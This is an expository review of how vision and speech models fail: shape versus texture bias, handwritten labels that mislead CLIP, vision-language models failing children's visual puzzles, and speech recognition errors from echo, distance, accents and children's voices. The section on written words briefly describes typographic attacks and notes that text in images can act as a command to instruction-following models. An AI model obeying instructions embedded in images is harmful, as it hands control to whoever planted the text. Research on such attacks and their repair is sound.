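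The training data does little to make networks learn whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and cannot relate distant patches to one another. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, its top five guesses included the correct label 70 percent of the time. They then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When the patch network was trained and tested on these pictures, its top-five accuracy was 10 percent. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81 percent, so the network's design had not forced it to prefer texture.

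Unlike pasture, elephant skin is part of the animal. No one can say that "cat" is the correct name for a cat-shaped thing with elephant skin. The experiment is therefore evidence of a difference in the features used, and it would be a mistake to count the texture choices as errors.

### Larger models moved towards shape

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87 percent for ViT-22B, a Google vision transformer trained on about 4 billion images. Most vision-language models use encoders with a similar design.

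Image generators relied even more on shape. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three of them into classifiers. Two of these, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, create pictures by removing noise. For each test picture, the researchers added noise and had the generator restore the picture once for each class, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat". They counted the class whose restored picture was closest to the original as the generator's answer. Imagen had a shape bias of 99 percent, Stable Diffusion 93 percent, and Parti, which works differently, 92 percent. Individual people ranged from 92 to 99 percent.

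Jaini and colleagues suspect that noise removal favours coarse structure over fine detail. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with similar noise supports this, with a shape bias of 57 percent compared with 21 percent for the ordinary version. The training goal may also matter, because a generator has to learn what the whole object looks like, while a classifier only needs features that separate its classes. But a high shape bias did not guarantee better recognition. On 17 sets of altered pictures, Imagen was right 71 percent of the time, and a vision transformer with a shape bias of 42 percent was right 73 percent of the time.

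The score also depends on how researchers prompt a model. With the same weights and pictures, CLIP scored 80 percent when Jaini and colleagues used one caption per class and 57 percent when they used 80 wordings.

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found a similar effect in vision-language models from 2023 and early 2024. When the models chose from a list of classes, their shape bias ranged from 53 to 74 percent, well above ResNet-50's but well below people's. By changing only the wording of the prompt, the researchers moved one model's shape bias between 49 and 72 percent with little effect on its accuracy. The encoder must therefore pass on both shape and texture, and the prompt affects which one decides the answer. The decoder had no consistent effect of its own. Eleven comparisons between a model and its encoder showed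 four significant differences, two towards shape and two towards texture.

Language may still help during the encoder's training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, on a small set of cue-conflict pictures, standard encoders relied mostly on texture, while those trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape.

### Was it texture at all?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the cue-conflict pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so it covers a larger area than the shape. They also point out that the transferred textures carry colours and pieces of contour, and that the icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have steered their choices towards shape.

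Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They used 800 photographs from 16 broad classes, most of them chosen because ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as that of an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

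| What the researchers disrupted | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 coped with the smoothed pictures but failed on the small tiles, which keep the texture. A network that relied mainly on texture should have done the reverse, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that this one relied on local shape. They acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial edges, which may hurt a network for reasons unrelated to shape, and that smoothing leaves some texture behind. Texture still mattered more to the network than to people in their tests, since the network lost 20 percent of its accuracy without it and people lost 2 percent.

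In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the shape bias score. A network that classifies 8 percent of pictures by shape and 2 percent by texture gets the same score as one that classifies 80 percent by shape and 20 percent by texture. The score can also rise as a network gets worse. When Kim and colleagues progressively lowered the precision of the weights in trained ResNets, accuracy on ImageNet fell but shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures rose. Many of those pictures are also hard to recognise. Choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the CNNs they tested classified 4 percent of cases by shape and 21 percent by texture.

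They replaced the old pictures with 6,000 cleaner ones, each made to present a recognisable shape or texture, and scored networks by how highly they ranked the correct label. On a scale from 0 (all shape) to 1 (all texture), ResNet-50 scored 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. The even balance is partly due to the choice of classes, because the researchers picked ten that people recognise by shape and ten that they recognise by texture.

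Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Geirhos and colleagues measured which cue a network follows when two conflict. Burgert and colleagues measured how much worse it does without a cue, and Kim and colleagues measured how well it does when given almost nothing but one cue. A network may recognise shapes fairly well and still follow texture when the two conflict, just as the combined cow classifier followed the background. So there is good evidence that ImageNet-trained CNNs weigh the cues differently from people, but not that they ignore shape. One test is not enough to compare a network with people, since CLIP nearly matches them when a cue is missing but falls well short of them when cues conflict.

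The features a network relies on also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on medical images and on aerial photographs. The medical networks relied more on colour and the aerial ones more on texture, probably because fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline.

### When a written word overrides the object

CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, and captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as those on a shop sign or a box. Written words are therefore another feature that helps predict the caption. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

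*SCAM* (2025) introduced a test for this effect. Nine contributors photographed objects in the same scenes with and without a handwritten word, so researchers can attribute a difference in accuracy to the word. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on misleading labels and household robots, reports that the word lowered accuracy by 26 percent on average across 99 vision-language models.

*Dyslexify* (2025) traces the effect to particular attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the image, in the second half of CLIP's layers. Switching these heads off improved accuracy on mislabelled pictures by up to 22 percent and reduced it by less than 1 percent on ordinary ones, though it also made the encoder worse at reading. The encoder must therefore have had information about the object all along, with the word outweighing it.

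Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, still found the problem in five versions of CLIP, and suppressing the responsible heads improved accuracy by up to 46.9 percent. Many vision-language models use CLIP as their encoder and can inherit the fault. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar repair to the encoders of several such models made their answers about pictures with misleading text substantially more accurate. Text inside a picture can also act as a command to models that follow instructions, as in the attacks described in *QuISE* (2026). The repairs require access to a model's weights, so these results don't show how strongly labels still mislead closed models such as GPT-5.4.

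### Same cases, different features

Only test pictures that show cows without grass, or grass without cows, can reveal that the pasture detector responds to grass, and whoever designs the test has to suspect this first. More pictures like those in the training data would not reveal it. Similarly, photographs of apples with no writing on them would not have exposed CLIP's dependence on written words.

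When a system fails on pictures unlike those it was trained on, the failure alone does not show which feature the system was relying on. Beery and colleagues found that their network did badly on pictures from new cameras, but they had to crop the pictures to learn that the surroundings were only part of the cause.

As long as the kind of picture doesn't change, a system that has learned a shortcut can appear indefinitely to have learned the human concept. Yuille and Liu recall that in Caltech101, an early collection of test pictures, fish were the only objects with water behind them. A water detector could have passed for a fish detector on any test drawn from that collection, but it would have missed fish on a fishmonger's counter.

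## Why do models that describe photographs well misread simple drawings?

Gemini 3 was among the models whose one-sentence descriptions of photographs came close to the best human ones, but a model of the same family got half of the answers wrong on puzzles for young children. The puzzles are simple drawings of tangled lines, stacks of blocks and rows of nearly identical shapes. Researchers have proposed that the decoder fails to use information from the encoder, that the encoder fails to capture the pattern, or that an expected answer influences the output more than the picture does. Each explanation has experimental support and fits some of the puzzles better than others.

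### Puzzles from children's workbooks

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a test of 388 questions that need little language or knowledge. They consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, picked about 100 example pictures and searched the web for similar ones. They threw out pictures that contained much text or required cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts independently agreed on the answer. The questions fall into 22 types.

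Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all 388 questions. The models ran at their highest reasoning setting, and Chen and colleagues averaged the results of three runs. The table shows results for some of the question types.

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a line through a tangle to its end | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
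| Count the blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find the identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Match a figure to its shadow | 100% | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| Count repeated patterns | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

The models did best on problems they could solve with a rule that is easy to put into words, such as "each figure turns by a quarter". They did worst at following lines and at counting blocks when some were hidden. However, Gemini scored 83.3 percent on a different line-following task on which most models scored close to zero, so it could follow some curves through crossings.

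In one task that Gemini failed, three lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described the cup's line as curving down, forming the outermost path on the left, running along the bottom and going up to the green bin, but the line ends at the blue bin. Gemini had switched lines at a crossing and swapped the destinations of the cup and the apple core.

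Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. That gap is only four puzzles, so a model's "age" on this test doesn't mean much. The comparison with adults on the full test is much more reliable.

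### Scores rose within months

These results are from models of late 2025, and some developers have since reported much better ones. In its own tests, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba found that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model it released in 2026, scored 65.7 percent, compared with 28.9 percent for the earlier Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size. The new model scored 85.6 percent in the team's tests with what it calls "CI", presumably a code interpreter.

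The size of the model cannot explain the jump from 28.9 to 65.7, so the cause is more likely to be the training. The model may have learned to use pictures better in general, or it may have been trained on puzzles of this kind, which are easy to collect and have answers a program can check. Qwen's figures do not show which. They also are not broken down by type of puzzle, so it is unclear whether line tracing improved along with the rest.

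A model with a code interpreter could write and run programs to enlarge part of a picture, compare two regions pixel by pixel or compute a path through a maze. That is as good as seeing the path for a user who wants the maze solved, but the model's score without the tool is better evidence about its vision.

Models that do well on other tasks can still do badly on these puzzles. In Qwen's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Qwen3.8-27B by 40.0 to 30.8 on a set of expert-level academic questions but scored 12.6 percent on the puzzles. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2 percent on BabyVision.

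### Questions chosen because models failed them

For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected questions from students in a graduate AI course. In October 2025 each student had to propose five questions that looked easy for people but that a leading chatbot got wrong. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that were too easy for models or too hard for people, which left 235. About 43 of these combine a picture with a written question and ask for an answer in text.

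On the questions with pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 58.7 percent. Each figure has a standard error of more than six points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Both models scored around 84 percent on the questions without pictures. Counting things in pictures was among the hardest tasks. The best model scored 57 percent on 21 such questions, and many scored between 30 and 40 percent.

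Because of how the students chose the questions, these scores don't measure how common failures are. Suppose a model answers 98 of every 100 easy questions correctly. A student who tries questions until the model gets one wrong will submit that one, and the model would score near zero on a test made entirely of such questions. It would score the same if it failed half of all easy questions, though the student would need fewer tries to find a failure.

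A test made of questions that models got wrong can show whether later models still have the same weaknesses. But a model's answers vary between attempts. If a model gets a question right half of the time and the student happens to record a wrong answer, the model will still get it right on half of later attempts without having improved. GPT-5, which was already available when the students wrote their questions, scored 37.8 percent on the picture questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.0 percent. Newer models scored well above that, so they did improve, but by less than a comparison with zero would suggest.

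Models also fail some questions that they can answer on another attempt. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 64.5 percent correct on the picture questions but solved 83.7 percent of them at least once in four attempts.

Santelmo and colleagues did not measure how well people do on their questions, and they acknowledge that the students' choices may reflect weaknesses particular to two models. Models have scored higher on other counting tests. In *Muse Spark 1.1 vs Muse Spark 1.3*, Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, reports counting scores of 76.6 and 74.3 percent for two of Meta's models. The pictures are different, so the gap does not measure the effect of the students' choices, but 57 percent should not be taken as models' general counting accuracy. BabyVision is the better guide to simple drawings because its makers chose puzzles based on what children can do rather than on what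 models get wrong.

### Circles, wires and dots

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) used even simpler drawings to find out which step goes wrong. Its test, BlindTest, has seven tasks, such as judging whether two circles overlap, counting how many times two lines cross and identifying which letter in a word is circled. Four leading models of the time averaged less than 60 percent, while a person would be expected to get everything right. When the researchers put much more space between the shapes, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. Evidently, the models could recognize circles but had trouble with the exact positions of two that almost touched.

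Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, tested whether models can combine evidence from distant parts of a picture. The tasks were to decide whether the same object appears in two images, to follow a trail of clues that each lead to the next place to look, and to trace a wire to its end. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely beat guessing on two variants of these tasks. Some of the models that failed had done well on earlier tests of simple shapes, so a model can judge one small region correctly without being able to link several.

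In *HueManity* (2025), Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues hid two characters in a field of coloured dots, as in the plates used to test for colour blindness. The best of nine vision-language models read 33.6 percent of the pictures when both characters were digits, and 3 percent when letters could occur too. People read 100 and 95.6 percent. The classifier ResNet-50 reached 96.5 and 94.5 percent after the researchers trained it on such pictures, so a fairly small network can learn the task. The vision-language models had no such training, which makes their comparison with ResNet-50 uneven, but people read the characters without special training too.

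### When the decoder does not use what it receives

To find out whether the information about two circles gets lost on the way, researchers can look at what comes out of the encoder. They freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and train a very simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its output. If v is the vector the encoder produces for a picture, the probe computes

p(circles overlap) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · v + b)))

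where w is a list of weights, one for each number in v, and b is a single number. Training adjusts only w and b. The probe can do nothing more than add up the encoder's numbers with fixed weights, so if it answers correctly for new pictures, the encoder must already have represented the overlap in a form that is easy to read off.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained such probes on encoders from open models and found enough information to solve their tasks. They concluded that the language model fails to turn that information into a correct answer. Outside researchers cannot probe the encoders of closed models such as GPT-4o, so the conclusion applies to those models only by analogy.

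Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with photographs in *Hidden in plain sight*. They read answers directly from the output of the encoders inside vision-language models. For example, to find which of several marked points in one photograph corresponds to a given point in another, one can compare the encoder's vectors for those points and pick the closest match. When the complete models were asked the same questions in words, they did far worse than their own encoders and often scored close to chance. The information was still accessible in later parts of the model, which suggests that the errors arise mainly in the language model, where the answer is produced.

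A probe has an advantage over the decoder because it learns from labelled examples of one question, whereas the decoder has to answer anything a user types. This difference helps explain why the decoder fails, but it doesn't cast doubt on the failure. If few captions and questions in the training data depend on whether two outlines touch, training does little to teach the decoder to use that part of the vector.

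Chen and colleagues propose a related explanation for BabyVision, which they call the "verbalization bottleneck". In their view, models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it and lose whatever language expresses badly, such as the exact curve of a boundary. In most such models, however, the decoder actually receives vectors, not words. The explanation fits better at the next stage, when the model writes out its reasoning. In the puzzle with the bins, "continues down" could describe either of two lines that leave a crossing, so the written reasoning doesn't specify which line to follow.

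Researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its written reasoning led to the right answer. After practice on 1,400 similar puzzles, its overall score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 percent. Its score on completing a flat pattern rose from 23.3 to 45.0 percent, but its score on connecting lines fell from 12.3 to 3.5 percent and on mazes from 20.0 to 15.0 percent. There were so few puzzles of each type that these falls amount to one or two puzzles, so the safest conclusion is that practice in written reasoning did not improve tracing, as the explanation predicts.

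The other result fits less well with the idea that words are the main obstacle. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions so that image generators could answer by drawing on the picture, for instance by marking the route through a maze. Drawing should avoid that obstacle, but the best generator, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3 percent right, and none of the three tested completed a single maze or line-connecting puzzle. The generators are different models with different training, and their answers were scored differently, so this result does not refute the idea, but it makes it unlikely that changing how models answer would be enough.

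### When the encoder has not learned the pattern

The dot pictures may be a different case. In *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry* (2025), Gao, Huang and colleagues present the Turing Eye Test, which uses four kinds of synthetic picture: words formed by the large-scale arrangement of an image, characters among coloured dots, characters bent in three dimensions, and invented signs that fuse several Chinese characters. Leading models failed the test almost completely.

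Gao and colleagues then trained parts of a model separately on such pictures. Neither training the language part nor adding solved examples to the prompt helped, but the model quickly learned the task when they trained the encoder. They concluded that the model fails mainly because its encoder generalises poorly to unfamiliar kinds of picture, rather than because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability.

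The language decoder's failure to learn the task is stronger evidence than the improvement from training the encoder. If the encoder's output had contained the hidden word in a usable form, the decoder should have learned to read it from examples, much as a linear probe does. The improvement is more ambiguous, because training may have made the encoder detect something it had missed, or may have only put information it already captured into a form the existing decoder could use. Testing the encoder with a probe before this training would help to decide between the two explanations.

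The results on circles and on hidden words are compatible because the pictures are so different. Outlines, edges and their positions matter in almost every photograph, so an encoder that represents photographs well will also represent these features. A letter that exists only as a difference in colour between scattered dots is rare in photographs and has no drawn edges. People join the dots into a figure effortlessly, but an encoder trained on web pictures gets little reward for doing so. It may therefore respond to the individual dots and their combined texture but miss the figure.

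Researchers therefore have to test each type of puzzle separately to find out which account is right. For most puzzle types in BabyVision, nobody has published a probe, and the score alone fits either account.

### When the expected answer wins

Models can also misread a picture that is perfectly clear. In *Vision language models are biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things so that the usual count was no longer correct, then asked models to count. They added a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and other game boards. The models' average accuracy was about 17 percent. They typically answered that a five-legged dog had four legs.

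A model would have answered correctly about an unaltered dog from the language prior alone. That prior can also be enough on harder tests. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model correctly answered 42.9 percent of a well-known set of college-level picture questions without the pictures.

The effect follows from how evidence and expectation combine. For the number of legs n, a reasoner who uses both would compute

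p(n | picture, "dog") ∝ p(picture | n) × p(n | "dog")

which has the same form as the product that older speech recognisers maximised. A vision-language model contains no such separate terms, but the arithmetic shows what can happen. Suppose that, for a dog, four legs are 10,000 times as likely as five before anyone looks, and that what the model takes from the picture favours five legs by 100 to 1. Four legs then still win by 100 to 1. If the same evidence came from a creature the model had no expectations about, five would win by 100 to 1.

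People also expect dogs to have four legs, but they count five in a picture of a five-legged dog because what they see outweighs that expectation. The strength of the language prior is therefore only half of the explanation. The other half is that the model extracts too little information from the picture, or uses too little of what it extracts, to override the prior. The same weakness links the miscounted legs to the touching circles. A decoder that makes poor use of exact positions can fall back on what an object is usually like when the object is familiar.

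Vo and colleagues found that removing the background from the altered pictures raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. They take this to mean that the background triggers the usual answer, though a plain background could also make the extra leg easier to see. Telling models to double-check, or to rely only on what the picture shows, raised accuracy by about two points, so models evidently cannot easily ignore their expectations when told to.

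### Which of these failures are about objects?

Misreading the dot pictures comes closest to a failure of the learned concept. For people, a 7 made of coloured dots is as much a 7 as a printed one. If a model reads printed digits but cannot read this one, its concept of a 7 covers fewer cases than theirs. Training can extend the concept, as ResNet-50's results show, but people did not need that training.

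The five-legged dog is nearly the reverse case. The model recognises the dog despite its extra leg, as people would, but miscounts the legs because it has correctly learned that dogs have four. A model with no concept of a dog would have less reason to answer "four".

Tracing a line requires a different ability, because the model has to keep track of one particular line from start to finish. Every line in a tangle is an equally good example of a line, so the concept "line" doesn't help the model decide which one leads to the blue bin. The same is true of mazes and wires. A model could therefore fail these puzzles even if its concept of "line" matched the human one exactly.

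Comparison puzzles also require noticing differences between shapes of the same kind. A person or a model would give the same name to two figures that differ only in the curve of one edge, so the name isn't enough to tell them apart. Training on captions rewards an encoder for giving similar representations to pictures that people describe in the same words. This may be one reason models describe a photograph well but cannot say which two of ten similar shapes are identical.

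Counting errors are harder to classify. A model may recognise every leg but miscount them, or it may mistake two overlapping legs for one. Only the second error concerns what the model treats as a leg. Santelmo and colleagues mention that models both overlook and merge objects in cluttered pictures. Either error can produce the same wrong total, so researchers would have to ask the model to mark each leg to find out which one it made.

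## In which conditions does speech recognition still break down?

The best speech recognisers now get about 2 to 5 percent of words wrong on the best-known English tests. Error rates are several times higher for young children, for conversation in echoing rooms, for some accents and dialects, and for speech that illness or injury has altered. Developers have greatly narrowed several of these gaps by training on recordings of these speakers, but the improvement does not always extend to other speech.

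### What a leaderboard average hides

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, runs a public ranking of automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems called the Open ASR Leaderboard. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its methods and gives results for 86 systems as of March 2026. The main score is the average word error rate on eight sets of English recordings. Cohere Labs Transcribe had the lowest, at 5.42 percent. The order changes quickly, and in July the company Modulate (2026) announced that its model ranked first of 88. Error rates are lower on a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* put the leader on that test at 2.3 percent. A model from the Chinese company StepFun took first place in September with 1.7 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top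 non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026).

These averages combine easy and hard material. NVIDIA's recogniser Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 averages 6.05 percent on the leaderboard. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) lists its separate scores, which range from 1.69 percent on audiobooks to 11.16 percent on meetings. Audiobook readers follow a written text and usually speak clearly into a good microphone. Their recordings supply two of the eight test sets, and recognisers have little room left to improve on those two. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports that the new model leads its strongest competitor by 0.12 percentage points on the easier audiobook set.

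Before scoring, a program removes punctuation, capitalization and filler words such as "um" from both transcripts and writes numbers in one standard form. This is fair to systems that leave fillers out on purpose, but the score does not measure how well a system transcribes punctuation or hesitations, which some users need. The main ranking covers only English, and a second one adds German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. On English recordings longer than 30 seconds, the best system had an error rate of 7.32 percent and Cohere's had 9.73 percent, though partly on different material.

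The average also treats all words alike, as Beaver complained. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, describe a test of 300 workplace recordings that contain 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths. Two recognisers had word error rates near 10 percent, but one preserved 87 percent of the values and the other 79 percent.

### The same words in a worse recording

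*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildASR, a test to find out which conditions cause the errors. The recordings are of real people speaking English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, some reading sentences and some in conversation. The researchers changed one property of the sound at a time and tested seven recognisers on the results. Since the words and the voice stay the same, any extra errors must come from the change.

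The researchers simulated rooms with different amounts of echo (reverberation) and microphones 4, 8 and 16 metres from the speaker (far-field sound). They also passed speech through two telephone codecs, which compress it for transmission, and flattened the peaks of the sound wave, as an overloaded microphone does (clipping). The table gives the English word error rates. The median is the middle score of the seven systems.

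| Condition | Read speech, average | Read speech, median | Read speech, worst system | Conversation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 4.1% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 19.9% |
| Reverberation | 9.5% | 5.1% | 31.0% | 31.9% |
| Far-field | 15.8% | 6.5% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 8.5% | 60.4% | 30.6% |
| Landline codec (G.711) | 10.4% | 4.2% | 48.3% | 20.5% |
| Mobile codec (GSM) | 5.2% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 22.9% |

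On read speech, most of the large increases each come from a single system. Nova 2, a commercial recogniser from Deepgram, has the worst scores for reverberation, far-field speech and clipping. Without it, the far-field average would be 6.6 percent and the clipping average 8.2 percent. The landline average is high because of Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba. When someone reads English aloud, a distant microphone is therefore a moderate problem for most of these systems, but it makes Nova 2's transcripts useless. Similar outliers may also affect the averages for conversation.

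Conversation is difficult to recognize even when the audio is not degraded. People talking informally tend to run words together, break off and start again. Tay and colleagues also point out that transcribers differ on whether to keep fillers and half-finished words, which may account for part of the 19.9 percent error rate. Reverberation adds 12 percentage points to that rate, compared with about 5 for read speech. Proportionally, the error rate for conversation rises by 60 percent, while the rate for read speech more than doubles.

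A system may handle distant or reverberant speech well in one language and badly in another. The error rates for Chinese, Japanese and Korean measure wrong characters instead of wrong words. Distance raised Qwen2-Audio's error rate on read speech from 9.1 to 10.1 percent in Chinese and from 12.7 to 57.0 percent in Korean. On conversation with reverberation, the seven systems' error rates averaged 25.7 percent in Chinese but above 45 percent in both Japanese and Korean. An average can also hide very bad transcripts within one language. As Tay and colleagues increased the reverberation for Qwen2-Audio, its error rate on the worst tenth of recordings rose faster than its average.

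People who transcribed samples from WildASR had an average error rate of 4.7 percent, so most of the speech was still intelligible. However, that average includes the easier parts of the test, and the team had already discarded recordings that nobody could understand. It does not show how well people transcribe speech at 16 metres or with clipped sound.

### Why echo and distance blur consonants

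Vowels are usually long and loud, while many consonants are short and faint. To say "t", a speaker blocks the air for a few hundredths of a second, leaving near-silence, then releases a burst of noise lasting perhaps 10 or 20 milliseconds. The sounds "p", "t" and "k" differ mainly in the frequencies of that burst and in how the next vowel begins. In a spectrogram with a new column every 10 milliseconds, the difference between "pea", "tea" and "key" takes up only a few columns.

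In a room, the microphone also picks up copies of the voice that have bounced off the walls and arrive late. Engineers describe a room by its reverberation time T, the time the echo takes to become 60 decibels quieter. After t seconds, the echo of a sound has faded by approximately

fading in decibels = 60 × t / T

Echo can hide a faint "f" that follows a vowel 20 decibels louder. In the middle setting of WildASR, an echo takes 0.8 seconds to fade by 60 decibels, so the vowel's echo needs about 0.27 seconds to fade to the level of the "f", which is normally over by then. The echo also fills the short silence before a "t" or "p", which is a cue for these sounds.

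Distance makes this worse because the energy of the direct sound falls with the square of the distance, while the echo is about equally strong throughout the room. The two are equal at a distance of roughly

d = 0.057 × √(V / T)

metres, where V is the volume of the room in cubic metres. For a room of 60 cubic metres and a reverberation time of half a second, d is about 0.6 metres. At 4 metres, the reflected sound carries some 40 times as much energy as the direct sound. Not all of this is harmful, because reflections that arrive within the first few hundredths of a second mostly reinforce the voice. The later ones cover up whatever the speaker says next, and Tay and colleagues name consonants as the sounds that suffer most.

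A transcript can still be accurate when some of these cues are lost. The telephone codecs remove all frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where "s" and "f" differ most, yet the median error rate on read English rose by less than one percentage point. The remaining frequencies and the rest of the sentence were usually enough to identify the word, and human listeners also rely on context.

### Several voices at once

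When two people talk at the same time, a microphone records the sum of their sound waves. Each point in the spectrogram mostly reflects whichever voice is louder at that frequency and moment, so one person's vowel can hide another's consonant. An overlapping voice is harder to filter out than the hum of a fan because it has the same features that the recogniser uses to detect speech. People in a room can use small differences between the sounds reaching their two ears to focus on one speaker, but a recording from a single microphone lacks those differences.

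Recognisers make more errors when several difficulties combine, as they do in meetings. Ashungafac and colleagues list error rates for open recognisers of 1.4 to 2.4 percent on audiobooks and 8.7 to 17.0 percent on the AMI corpus, a collection of recorded meetings. Parliamentary debates from four African countries, with background noise and overlapping speakers, were harder still. The best general-purpose systems got 18 percent of the words wrong, and GPT-4o Transcribe got 64 percent wrong.

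Overlapping speech is only one possible cause of these errors, because people in meetings also speak informally and people in parliament use names and terms that a recogniser may not have learned. WildASR does not separate the causes either, since it leaves out overlapping speakers. Meeting minutes also have to record who said what, so a low word error rate alone would not be enough.

### Children and older adults

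WildASR also includes groups of speakers who are rare in training data. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates among the seven systems.

| Speakers | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 18.2–29.4% | 23.4–65.1% |
| Older adults | 0.2–2.9% | 18.6–52.6% |
| People with various accents | 2.2–6.8% | 7.5–62.5% |

In English, only the children's speech caused serious recognition problems. Children's higher pitch alone does not explain the errors. Tay and colleagues synthesised child speech from transcripts of the real recordings. Whisper Large V3, an open recogniser from OpenAI, had an error rate of 3.7 percent on the synthetic speech and 21.7 percent on the real speech. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real children.

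The very low error rates for older English speakers are limited evidence that speech recognition works well for old people, because the group starts at age 50 and the recordings come from a high-quality collection made for speech synthesis. The Chinese recordings are of very old people in conversation, so part of the gap in error rates between the two languages comes from differences in the speakers and recordings.

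The Chinese results also depend on how the instruction is worded. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same instruction in ten wordings, its error rate on Chinese children's speech had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 points in English. Because a change of wording can improve the transcript that much, unclear speech cannot be the only cause of the errors.

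### Is it the accent or the words?

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues found that commercial recognisers made about twice as many errors on African American Vernacular English as on standard American English. Ashungafac and colleagues cite this result and a later audit of speakers born in 171 countries, which found the highest error rates among people from sub-Saharan Africa. In their own benchmark, they tested 19 recognisers on English from 11 African countries, and the table shows word error rates for four of the recognisers. Ashungafac and colleagues work at Intron, which makes Sahara V2 and trained it on African speech.

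| Material | Parakeet 0.6B v2 | Whisper Large V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sahara V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read speech, partly medical | 30.2% | 26.5% | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Conversation | 11.2% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| Spoken numbers | 22.6% | 18.1% | 16.4% | 4.3% |
| African personal names | 65.6% | 73.1% | 67.4% | 12.4% |

Parakeet and Whisper have error rates of about 2 percent on audiobooks, so the drop in accuracy on African read speech is very large. Accent cannot be the whole cause, because on the African conversations the general systems did about as well as Sahara, and Parakeet's error rate was almost the same as on the AMI meetings. The general systems did worst on personal names, which a recogniser is unlikely to write correctly if its training data never contained them. Medical terms probably explain part of the trouble with read speech. Vocabulary does not explain all the errors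 either, because the general systems got 15 percent or more of the numbers wrong, and numbers are common words.

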